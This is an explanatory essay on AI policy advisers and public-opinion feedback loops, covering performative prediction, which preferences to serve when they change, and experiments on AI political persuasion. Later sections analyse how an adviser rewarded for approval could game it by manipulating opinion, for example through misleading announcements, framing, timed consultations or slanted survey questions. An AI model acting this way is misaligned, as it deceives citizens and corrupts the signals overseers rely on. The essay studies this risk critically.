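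Smaller steps can settle the loop when the public overreacts against policy, but not when it reacts strongly in the same direction. With opinion = 1.2 × policy − 10, opinion and policy match at 50. If the budget starts at 55 and moves each time to the level people support, they support 56, then 57.2, then 58.6. If it moves only half the distance each time, it still moves away from 50, but more slowly.

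In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies a version of this linear example in which opinion has a part that does not depend on the model, here the 60, and a part that does. One remedy Hardt analyzes is penalizing large predictions during training. In the simplest case, the penalty divides every retrained prediction by 1 + δ, where designers choose δ. Retraining converges if the reaction is smaller in size than 1 + δ, so a δ of 1 is enough for a reaction of −1.2. But the penalty stops the swings by making the adviser recommend less than people want, so the budget settles at 60 / 3.2, or about 18.8, instead of 27.3.

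Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to find the stable point, even when retraining would never reach it. In the example, the budget fell by 6, from 30 to 24, and opinion then rose by 7.2, to 31.2. Dividing 7.2 by −6 gives the reaction, −1.2, and the adviser can then work out the 60 and the stable point. An error of 2 billion in the last survey would move the estimated stable point by only about half a billion. But it would put the estimated reaction anywhere from about −0.9 to −1.5, so the adviser could not be sure whether ordinary retraining would settle. The method also assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession alters what people want, the adviser will wrongly attribute its effect to the policy.

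### Stable is not the same as best

A stable point is the best policy for the opinions it produces, but another policy might produce different opinions and satisfy them better. Researchers call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each possible model is measured on the data it would produce.

The two coincide in the budget example because at 40 the budget matches average opinion exactly. Now suppose that a larger program also divides people more, so that the standard deviation of the budgets they support is half the actual budget. The adviser's loss is the average squared distance between the actual budget and the one each person supports. This equals the squared distance between the actual budget and the average supported budget, plus the squared standard deviation.

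| Budget | Average budget people support | Squared distance from the average | Squared standard deviation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (stable) | 40 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 36 (best) | 42 | 36 | 324 | 360 |

At 36 the average person would like more, but people disagree less, and total dissatisfaction is lower. Retraining from there would raise the budget to match the average opinion of 42, and the budget would end up back at 40. Each round of retraining treats the amount of disagreement as fixed, although the budget helped to cause it. The best policy can therefore look like a mistake when compared with the latest survey.

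The difference is small in this example, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable solutions can be far from optimal. They found conditions under which the loss, including the model's effect on the data, has a single minimum, so a search that keeps reducing the loss will find the best model. They also designed methods for this search. Using these methods requires information about how people respond to policies other than the current one, which governments can get only by trying those policies or relying on evidence from elsewhere.

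Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, worked out how precisely developers can estimate both kinds of point from limited data. For stable points, their results require weak feedback, as the original guarantee does. An adviser could use such methods to report a range for where policy would settle instead of a single figure.

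### Strong feedback and many policies

When feedback is strong, finding a stable point directly, instead of by retraining, is easy with one budget, as the example with −1.2 showed, but can be practically impossible with many policies that affect one another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable point is "PPAD-complete" once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly.

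The proof holds even when the loss is quadratic and opinion responds linearly to policy, as in the budget example. If budgets could take any value, this case would reduce to a set of linear equations that a computer could solve easily. The problem becomes hard when each policy has limits, such as a budget that cannot fall below zero. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, for any method that learns only from retraining results, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of policies.

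The hardness proof requires feedback stronger than 1, by an amount that depends on the precision required. For a rough answer, the feedback must exceed 1 by a fixed amount, while for a very precise one a tiny excess is enough. In a narrow range just above 1, ordinary retraining may fail, but the researchers found an efficient method that works. These hardness results concern the worst case. A real set of budgets might be much easier, but designers have no general guarantee that more computing power will find a stable point.

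Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. They use algorithms that make one choice per round and learn from the result. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight, and the algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that picking at random from the models such an algorithm has used is stable up to an error equal to the average regret, so no single model would have done better on average, by more than that error, on the data the mixture produced. The result holds however people respond, even if they respond to the whole history of earlier models.

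They illustrate it with an example in which ordinary retraining never settles. In policy terms, let 0 mean no program and 1 a full program. People ask for the full program when they have half of it or less, and for none when they have more. No policy is stable, so an adviser that retrains only on the latest answer will recommend 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If it starts from 0 and retrains on every answer it has received, it next recommends 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57, and gradually approaches a half. In this case a half is also the policy with the lowest loss.

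The theorem is harder to use in government than in online advertising. A country cannot easily draw its health budget at random every year, though it could give different districts different versions of a program. Time is a bigger obstacle. For gradient descent, a standard way of training models in small steps, the general guarantee improves with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the possible error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. A website can run a hundred rounds in a day, but annual budgets would take a century, and the public's reactions would change in that time. The guarantee also covers only stability, so the mixture may still be far from the best policy.

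### Two parties and ever wider swings

Elected governments also form a loop with public opinion, and some observers think the swings in the American one are growing. The political scientist Lee Drutman (2026) argues in *The Democratic Party is about to make the most predictable mistake* that public opinion always turns against the party in power. Governing parties lose about two to three percentage points of the vote from one election to the next, a pattern known as the cost of ruling. In a two-party system, voters who are tired of one party can only switch to the other. Drutman compares this to a thermostat with two settings, which "oscillates with increasing amplitude".

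Having two settings does not by itself make swings grow. A household furnace has only two, on and off, and keeps a room within a few degrees of the right temperature. Suppose one party always raises health spending by 10 billion a year, the other always cuts it by 10 billion, and voters choose between them based on spending a year earlier. Spending that starts at 85 billion rises to 115 billion, falls back to 85 billion, and then repeats. The swings continue because neither party can make a small adjustment, but they stay the same size. Swings are also limited in Gros's model. The average distance from balance rises only from 0.24 at a sensitivity of 20 to 0.27 at a sensitivity of 80, because the public's response levels off when the system is far from balance.

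The swings widen only if the two settings move apart. Drutman argues that they do, saying Republicans become more radical each time they lose power and each round brings more aggressive electoral maps and deeper distrust of the results. So the claim depends on polarization increasing with every turn, which the thermostat comparison does not explain.

Election results do not show the swings steadily widening. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, the president's party lost 54 House seats in 1994, 63 in 2010 and 40 in 2018, each time in the first midterm after it won unified control of government. By Drutman's own account, the 2022 loss was in single digits and the mildest of the group. Seat losses are an imperfect measure because they depend on how many districts are competitive, and they are a poor guide to how far policy moved.

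Some opinion data fit the argument better. The swing in American opinion on immigration since 2020 was much larger than the one between 2006 and 2009, and demand for social spending now reacts to the president's party, which it did not in Wlezien's 1995 study. But one large swing on one issue does not establish a trend, and conditions at the border probably caused part of it. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) found in *Beyond the Thermostat* that opinion does not behave like a thermostat on issues where the parties do not regularly take opposite sides, so those issues have no such swing that could grow larger.

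It is also unclear how much an adviser could reduce the cost of ruling. Liberty Nation reports Wlezien's estimate that nearly half of that cost in presidential elections comes from governments moving policy too far. Drutman puts more weight on causes that better-calibrated policy would not remove, such as people's tendency to remember disappointments and the news media's focus on whoever is in charge.

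Drutman's remedy is a system with more parties, in which voters can strengthen one member of a governing coalition at the expense of another without replacing the whole government. According to Drutman, the cost of ruling is significantly lower in multiparty democracies. Such a system can make small corrections, and so can an AI policy adviser, but only if governments of both parties use it. If one party follows its advice to raise health spending gradually from 80 billion toward 100 billion, and the other returns spending to 80 billion whenever it wins, policy will swing with the elections however carefully the designers set the gain.

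## Past, present or future preferences as the target

A well-chosen gain can keep policy from swinging, but an adviser still has to decide which preferences to serve when people change their minds. In Stockholm, an adviser would have cancelled the congestion charge if it served the public's preferences in 2005, but introduced it if it served their preferences in 2007.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this kind of conflict. They focused mainly on AI assistants and individual users, but suggest that the model could also describe a group's combined preferences. A road charge with invented numbers can illustrate this use.

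### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. The AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, which affects the next state. A reward function scores every step, and the best course of action is the one with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function never changes, the model cannot represent people whose preferences change.

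The dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues can. It consists of

- states of the world, such as how congested the roads are
- preference states, meaning the outlooks people could come to have, including their beliefs and moods
- actions, such as charging drivers or not charging them
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and next preference state after an action
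- a separate reward function for each preference state.

Each reward function rates every action, whatever people prefer when the action happens. Opponents of a charge can therefore give a low rating even to a future in which everyone has come to like the charge.

Suppose an adviser decides each year, for five years, whether a city should have a road charge. The public opposes the charge at first, accepts it after a year with it, and opposes it again after any year without it. The table shows how the public rates a single year.

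| Preferences | A year without the charge | A year with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0 | −6 |
| Accepting | −2 | 4 |

Five years with the charge are worth −30 by the opposed public's ratings and 20 by the accepting public's. Five years without it are worth 0 and −10, respectively.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by every preference people could come to hold. The road charge is ambiguous because the opposed public would never have the charge and the accepting public would always have it. A change in preferences does not always create ambiguity. If people came to rate the charge −1 instead of −6, but still rated its absence 0, having no charge would be best by both sets of preferences.

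The problem would remain even if the designers treated preferences as another fact about the world, like traffic, and wrote a single reward function that depends on them. They would still have to decide how to score the first year of the charge, which people dislike at the time and approve of later.

### Eight objectives for one road charge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which scores a plan differently. In the table, doing nothing means having no charge.

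| Objective | How it scores a plan | Charge every year | No charge | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each year by the preferences people hold that year | 10 | 0 | Charge |
| Final | Every year by the preferences people hold at the end | 20 | 0 | Charge |
| Initial | Every year by the preferences people held at the start | −30 | 0 | No charge |
| Natural-shifts | Each year by the preferences people would have held that year if the adviser had done nothing | −30 | 0 | No charge |
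| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but excluding any plan that alters how preferences develop | Excluded | 0 | No charge |
| Myopic | The current year only, by current preferences | −6 in the first year | 0 | No charge |
| Privileged | Every year by one set of preferences that the designers choose | −30 or 20 | 0 or −10 | Depends on the choice |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | By every preference people could come to hold, excluding any plan that is worse than doing nothing by one of them | −30 and 20 | 0 and −10 | No charge |

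With the real-time objective, the first year of the charge scores −6 and each later year scores +4. An adviser that plans two years ahead will reject the charge, and one that plans three years ahead will recommend it. The recommendation therefore depends on a technical setting. The objective also assumes that ratings from different times are on the same scale. If opponents exaggerated and rated the charge −20, the five-year total would be −4 and the adviser would reject it. Supporters could then exaggerate in the other direction, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two sides would keep doing this without end.

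An adviser that maximizes the real-time objective can even recommend something that people dislike at every moment. In one of their examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0. The intervention makes the person easier to please, so the ratings rise to 25 for inaction and 20 for intervening again. The person always prefers inaction by 5 points. Over five steps, inaction totals 25 points, while intervening in the first four steps and stopping for the last totals 85. A policy equivalent might be a publicity campaign that everyone considers a waste of money but that leaves people happier with everything else.

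The final objective reflects the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It favors the charge even if the adviser plans only one year ahead, because by the end of that year the public rates the charge at 4. It gives no weight to earlier objections. An adviser with this objective would recommend any policy that people came to like enough, regardless of how, so it has a strong reason to shift opinion.

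The initial objective protects people from having their objections overridden, but can tie them to opinions they no longer hold. If the charge already exists and people accept it, the adviser will recommend keeping it permanently, even if a scandal over the revenue later turns the public against it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Surveying people periodically may not prevent it, since people who have got used to the charge will ask to keep it.

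Serving people's initial preferences can also leave them permanently dissatisfied. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an AI adviser serving residents' initial preferences would keep a road charge that they had asked for but came to hate.

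The natural-shifts objective judges each year's policy by the preferences people would have had that year without the adviser. Suppose growing concern about air pollution would lead the public to accept a charge from the fourth year, even if the city had never tried one. An adviser using this objective would then recommend a charge in the last two years, while one using the initial objective would still recommend against it. But the natural-shifts objective leaves out any acceptance that comes from living with the charge, as seems to have happened in Stockholm. It also assumes that preferences develop well without the adviser, although misleading news could be shaping them.

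The constrained real-time objective goes further and excludes every plan that would affect preferences, even for the better. It would exclude a popular school reform if the reform made parents care more about schools. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction was the only plan left.

An adviser with the myopic objective acts only on the latest survey. Unlike one with the initial objective, it would drop the charge after a scandal turned people against the charge. But it would never introduce it in the first place, because the drawbacks come before the benefits. It also overlooks delayed harm. In one example, a recommendation system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing a reader misleading headlines, which please the reader at first but later leave them disillusioned.

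It is not always obvious whether a system is myopic. An adviser that picks each year's policy for its predicted effect on approval at the next election makes one decision at a time but still plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on a long-term measure, it can end up making the same choices as one designed to plan.

The privileged objective works well if the designers choose the right preferences, but it offers no method for choosing them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for a less drastic option, a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want. In the road charge example, the average favors the charge if the preferences that accept it get more than half the weight. Someone still has to set the weights, and if the city reconsiders them every year, it may abandon the charge just after people have been through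 the most difficult period.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability ("ParetoUD"), sets two conditions for the plan an adviser chooses. First, the plan must be at least as good as inaction by every preference people could come to hold. Second, no other plan that meets the first condition may be at least as good by every preference and better by at least one. The charge fails the first condition because the opposed public rates it at −30.

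This is close to a test that Pettigrew proposed for "nudges", the small changes governments make to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and argued that people should agree both before and after. The road charge passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's.

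ParetoUD's main weakness is that it often permits only inaction, but it can permit more when the adviser has more options. Suppose the opposed public would give new bus lanes 1 point a year, and the accepting public, which wants a charge but still prefers bus lanes to nothing, would give them −1. Choosing bus lanes every year would then pass both conditions.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be useful, and they doubt that a simple solution exists. They remain fairly optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

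A system can follow one of these objectives even if nobody chose that objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning someone's preferences once and then acting on them for a long time resembles the initial objective. Among the policy prototypes, Policy Dreamer is close to the initial objective because it collects preferences before a policy exists. Democratic AI is closer to the final objective because it counts the votes of people who have tried a rule.

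### Why the ratings are not enough

Two of Carroll and colleagues' examples have identical ratings and transitions but describe very different situations. In one, an AI trainer nudges a woman to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges when she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has more energy. In the other, an AI shows a man conspiracy theories that he would have preferred never to see, and he becomes a believer who wants more. The road charge has the same structure with smaller numbers.

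Most people would want the AI to leave the man alone. The trainer is a harder case, and Carroll and colleagues marked its nudges as difficult to assess. But anyone who approves of the nudges and objects to the conspiracy theories needs a reason beyond the ratings and transitions, because a formula that uses only those must treat both cases alike.

To tell such cases apart, designers need to know what changed people's minds. Residents who learn from a year of quieter streets have a better claim to be heard than residents who have seen only the city's advertising. This information can be hard to get. Stockholm had six surveys about its charge, and Eliasson still could not say for certain why support had risen.

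### A public whose ideal stays fixed

Much of the difficulty disappears if the public is purely thermostatic, meaning that its ideal level of policy never changes. Suppose people always want health spending of 100 billion. Spending starts at 80 billion, and the adviser can change it by up to 10 billion a year. In the first survey, people say they want an increase. Two years later, spending has reached 100 billion and they no longer want it to rise.

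If the designers record "wants an increase" as a preference, people will seem to have changed their minds, and the designers will again have to decide whether the adviser should serve past, present or future preferences. An adviser serving the initial preference would add 10 billion every year and reach 130 billion after five years.

This puzzle arises because the designers recorded the public's relative preference instead of its ideal level of spending. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it, and doubt that this should count as a change in preferences. If the designers instead score each year by the distance between spending and the ideal level of 100 billion, one reward function covers the whole period. Past, present and future preferences are then the same, so it makes no difference which of them the adviser serves.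 Under all eight objectives, the adviser recommends raising spending to 100 billion and stopping. The only exception is that a myopic adviser would still reject a policy with early costs and later benefits, such as a hospital that takes years to build.

The ideal can also change for reasons unrelated to policy. Suppose an epidemic raises it from 100 billion to 120 billion at the start of the third year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the adviser can foresee this and can set spending at any level, and that spending would stay at 80 billion if the adviser did nothing.

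| Objective | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time, natural-shifts, constrained real-time, myopic | 100 | 120 |
| Initial | 100 | 100 |
| Final | 120 | 120 |
| Privileged | 100 or 120 | The same as in years 1 and 2 |
| ParetoUD | Anything from 100 to 120 | Anything from 100 to 120 |

This case is still normatively ambiguous by the formal definition, but the disagreement between objectives is mild. Four of the objectives give people what they want in every year. The initial objective does not account for the epidemic, and for the first two years the final one leads to spending 20 billion more than anybody wants.

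The hard conflict arises when the policy itself changes the public's ideal. In the road charge example, the public's ideal charge is zero while there is no charge, and rises to the actual charge once people have lived with it. In both cases the ideal matches the policy, so R is zero and people surveyed say they are content. An adviser that tracks the ideal level will therefore keep whichever policy is already in place. Tracking the ideal level avoids mistaking satisfied demand for a change of mind, but it gives the adviser no basis for choosing between two policies when people come to accept either one.

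### When the "person" is a public

People react differently to the same policy. Suppose that before the charge, 80 out of 100 residents rate a year of it at −8 and the other 20 rate it at 2. After a year, 80 residents rate it at 7, but 20 of the original opponents still rate it at −8. The average has risen from −6 to 4, as in the example. An adviser that sees only averages will conclude that the public has accepted the charge, even though a fifth of the residents dislike it as much as before.

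Applying ParetoUD to each resident would protect this group, but it would also give every resident a veto. Carroll and colleagues based ParetoUD on the game-theory principle that nobody in a deal should prefer to leave it. That is a reasonable demand for a single person at different times. But in a city of a million people, almost any policy makes somebody worse off than doing nothing, so the adviser could recommend very little.

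Groups' preferences may also change at different speeds. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) used language models to simulate how the values of social groups develop in China and the United States. In the simulations, younger groups in both countries were more sensitive to outside events, and American groups were more volatile than Chinese ones. If younger residents accept a road charge within a year and older ones take a decade, the adviser's final objective will depend on the end date its designers choose.

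Over longer periods, the makeup of the electorate changes. If 2% of a city's voters die or leave each year and are replaced, about a third of the electorate will be new after 20 years. Support for the charge could grow even if nobody changed their mind, because the new voters have never known the city without it. The final objective would let these voters outweigh the people who lived through the difficult first years. The initial objective would hold them to the opinions of people who are no longer there. Pettigrew's test does not apply to new voters, because they have no earlier opinion of the charge to compare with their present one.

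Several of the objectives also need a baseline, a description of what would happen if the adviser did nothing. Researchers have struggled to agree on one even for social media. To measure how much a platform's algorithm influences its users, they have compared it with showing posts in date order, with random recommendations and with no platform at all.

For a government, doing nothing could mean keeping the present law, following the plans officials had before they consulted the adviser, or having no policy in that area. The choice can change the recommendation. Suppose the five years begin with the road charge already in place and accepted. If doing nothing means keeping the present law, every objective recommends keeping the charge, unless the designers privilege the opposed preferences. If doing nothing means having no charge, the natural-shifts objective recommends keeping the charge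 for one year and then abolishing it. The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD recommend abolishing it at once, although the public wants to keep it.

The road has no natural price, either. Free use is also a policy, and people get used to it and form preferences around it, so a designer who treats free roads as the neutral starting point has already taken a side in the dispute.

### How serving past values could slow change

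An adviser can become tied to past preferences just by updating slowly, even if no one chose the initial objective. Tomašev and colleagues studied how this could affect social norms, using a model in which personal assistants pull users toward an estimate of the users' earlier values.

In one version, the values that work best in society drift at a steady speed, and people try to keep up by learning from experience. The distance by which people's values trail behind is

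lag = speed of drift × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the share of the gap that the assistant closes each time it updates its estimate, and w is how quickly people learn for themselves. The simulation's defaults are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. With these values, people trail by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If λ rises to 0.5, so that the assistant updates faster, the lag falls to 24. Most of the extra lag therefore comes from the assistant's outdated estimate of its user.

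Tomašev and colleagues then let institutions respond to people's average values. People who hold on to old values slow down the institutions, and slower institutions give people less reason to change. The researchers call this the "double stagnation effect". Society as a whole changes at a speed of

speed of change = outside speed / (1 + (k / w) × (1 + α / λ))

The outside speed is how fast technology and other outside forces would change society if institutions did not respond to people's values. The strength of the institutions' response to those values is k. If k equals w, society changes at half the outside speed when the assistant has no pull, and at a third of that speed with the default settings.

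A policy adviser would affect institutions more directly than a personal assistant does. If developers trained it on ten-year-old surveys, it would recommend laws that suited the public of ten years ago. If people then got used to those laws, their opinions would move back toward those in the old surveys, and new surveys would seem to confirm the recommendations.

This argument rests on equations and simulations, with no data on real people. The model also has a fixed population, although generational replacement is one of the main ways opinion on cultural issues has changed. More importantly, it assumes that society is drifting in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an AI tied to older values might protect people in such cases.

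Their proposed remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull when people are out of step with current conditions. In their simulation, this worked only if the assistant also updated its estimate faster. Otherwise the estimate stayed where it was, and the assistant drew people back toward their old values once its pull returned. The remedy also requires the assistant to know which values suit current conditions, which people disagree about in politics.

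### Forecasting future values

The opposite approach is to aim at values that people do not hold yet. The case for it is strongest when decisions last a long time. A railway or a pension system will mostly serve people whose opinions no survey can record today, and earlier generations supported many laws that later ones found unjust. A good forecast could help an adviser avoid building outdated preferences into something permanent.

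Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, gave a language model results from the General Social Survey up to a certain year and asked it to predict a later result. On 16 questions, a model given results up to 2010 missed the 2024 figures by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 points for assuming that nothing would change after 2010. Even this modest advantage may overstate the model's forecasting ability, because its training data ran to September 2021 and could have included much of the change it was supposed to predict.

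A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. Part of the fall may come from the survey's move from interviews to online questionnaires, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a forecaster that extends past trends is likely to fail when opinion turns against a recent change, which is when an adviser most needs a warning.

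*Beyond Static Snapshots* tried to account for sudden changes by giving models information about social events along with each group's current values. This improved predictions by up to 31% over a simpler method on questions the models had seen before, and by up to 34% on new ones. An adviser could perhaps forecast opinion under different policies similarly, by treating each proposed policy as an event.

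Some of the "values" forecast in Ghenis's study depend on what the government does. Four of the questions asked whether the country was spending too little on education, health, the environment or racial issues, so the answers are preferences relative to current spending. If an adviser forecasts that more people will say "too little" about education, and the government raises spending in response, fewer people may say it. The forecast would then be wrong because the government acted on it. Forecasting the level of spending people want would avoid this problem, unless the policy also changed that level.

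A forecast of what people will want also doesn't show that they will be right to want it. People may come to accept a policy because it works, or because they have forgotten the alternative. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI already knew every preference people could come to hold and how each action would change them. The adviser in the road charge example has the same perfect foresight, but whether it recommends the charge still depends on which of the eight objectives it follows.

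## The incentive to change the public's mind

An adviser rewarded for leaving the public content can bring the relative preference, R, to zero by moving policy toward the public's ideal or by moving the ideal toward policy. In the health case, with spending at 80 billion and an ideal of 100 billion, the adviser can recommend another 20 billion or a publicity campaign that convinces people 80 billion is enough. The campaign is cheaper, and a survey of only whether people want more or less spending will give the same result either way.

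If its designers score the adviser on the size of the gap, a search for high-scoring plans can turn up the campaign as easily as the spending increase. This can happen even if the adviser has no wish to manipulate people.

### When influence is the best plan

Carroll and colleagues define an AI's course of action as influencing preferences if they develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An influence incentive exists when every one of the AI's best courses of action influences preferences. If at least one of them does not, there is no incentive by this definition, although the AI might still choose one that does.

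The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate persuasion. An adviser that recommended the Stockholm congestion charge only to reduce traffic would still have influenced preferences if living with the charge led residents to accept it. The definition also applies whether the influence is good or bad.

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the incentive must appear for the real-time objective, which scores each year by the preferences people hold that year. People can have only two sets of preferences, every action has a certain result, and one action permanently switches people from their original preferences to the new ones. Suppose that in the long run people with the new preferences would give higher average ratings than the AI could ever get from people with the original ones. Then, if the AI plans far enough ahead, all its best plans include the switch, however much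 people dislike it at the time, because the switch can lower ratings only once and the higher ratings continue every year.

Suppose people rate their health service at 50 each year. A campaign to lower their expectations annoys them, so they rate the service at only 20 that year. Afterwards they expect less and rate the same service at 60 every year.

| Years the adviser plans for | Total without the campaign | Total with the campaign |
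|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 150 | 140 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 250 | 260 |
| 10 | 500 | 560 |

An adviser that plans five or more years ahead will recommend the campaign, even though the service never improves. Even if the campaign raised later ratings only from 50 to 51, an adviser that plans 32 or more years ahead would recommend it.

The result depends on the change being permanent, because how long persuasion lasts matters as much as how strong it is. If people's old expectations came back after two years, the campaign would gain 20 points and lose 30, and the adviser would reject it.

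### Short and long planning horizons

Designers could stop the adviser from recommending this campaign by having it plan only one year ahead. A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time to carry out or produce results. However, it also keeps the adviser from considering the later harm of influence that pleases people at first.

Suppose hospital waiting times have fallen by a tenth, and an adviser considers only approval in the next quarterly survey. The adviser can recommend announcing that waiting times have halved. Approval rises by 8 points that quarter, then stays 3 points below its usual level for the next four quarters as patients discover the truth. Summed over the five quarters, the announcement loses 4 points, but the adviser recommends it because the loss comes after the survey. An adviser that planned a year ahead would see a net loss. YouTube explored longer horizons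 for its recommendations partly to avoid a similar problem with clickbait.

A horizon of two or three years would prevent both the campaign and the false announcement, but the gains from other kinds of influence come at different times. A promise of tax cuts that never come might raise approval for three years and reduce it for the next ten. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

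### Ways to shift opinion

A policy adviser has more ways to change opinion than a chatbot does, and some don't look like persuasion. For example, the policy itself can change opinion, because people may come to accept it, as they did with Stockholm's congestion charge. An adviser rewarded for later approval would favor policies people get used to over equally useful ones they keep complaining about.

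An adviser could also schedule each consultation for when people are most likely to agree with its advice. Stockholm's referendum, for example, would probably have gone the other way if it had been held before the trial.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an AI does from how it presents information and options. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. An adviser could likewise describe a budget as money protected or as money withheld. It could also recommend making its preferred option the default, which applies to everyone who does nothing. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. Many people have only weak preferences about policy.

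Choosing the survey questions may be the easiest method, because it can close the measured gap between policy and public preferences without changing either the policy or anyone's mind. In New York, the Manhattan toll looked popular or unpopular in the same poll, depending on the question. An adviser that wrote its own questions could get either result.

The adviser could also talk to citizens directly. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured opinions before and after voice conversations with an AI, on a scale from "not far enough" to "too far", which is close to a measure of relative preference. All the AI conversations shifted people's answers compared with a control group, although no policy had changed in the meantime.

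### How far AI can move political opinion

The largest experiments took place in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

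Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI-written messages also shifted opinion, even on polarizing policies such as a carbon tax.

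Newer models persuade better than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared these models with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

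Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. An adviser scored on a survey right after a consultation would benefit from the full effect, but one scored the following year would have to keep persuading people to maintain it. Conversation alone fits Theorem 1 poorly because most of the change is temporary. Acceptance of Stockholm's charge lasted for years, so policies that people get used to may give an adviser a stronger long-term incentive.

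People's opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American election experiments in which a six-minute conversation with an AI shifted support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a short conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An adviser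 that counted petitions or consultation responses as public demand could therefore raise measured demand by mobilizing people who already agreed with its proposal, without changing anyone's opinion.

All these experiments paid people to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

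| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of the first group never saw basic income mentioned. Those who did see it changed their minds much less than the people who had the open conversation. Users in the first group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because people rarely have long political conversations with chatbots.

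A policy adviser might get that chance more often. If a government uses AI to interview citizens about a budget, as Anthis and colleagues did, everyone who takes part is there to discuss policy. The effect of a single open conversation is then a better guide than the eight-week result. But most citizens never answer a consultation, so the adviser could change the responses it receives much more easily than national opinion.

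### Whether an adviser would learn to do this

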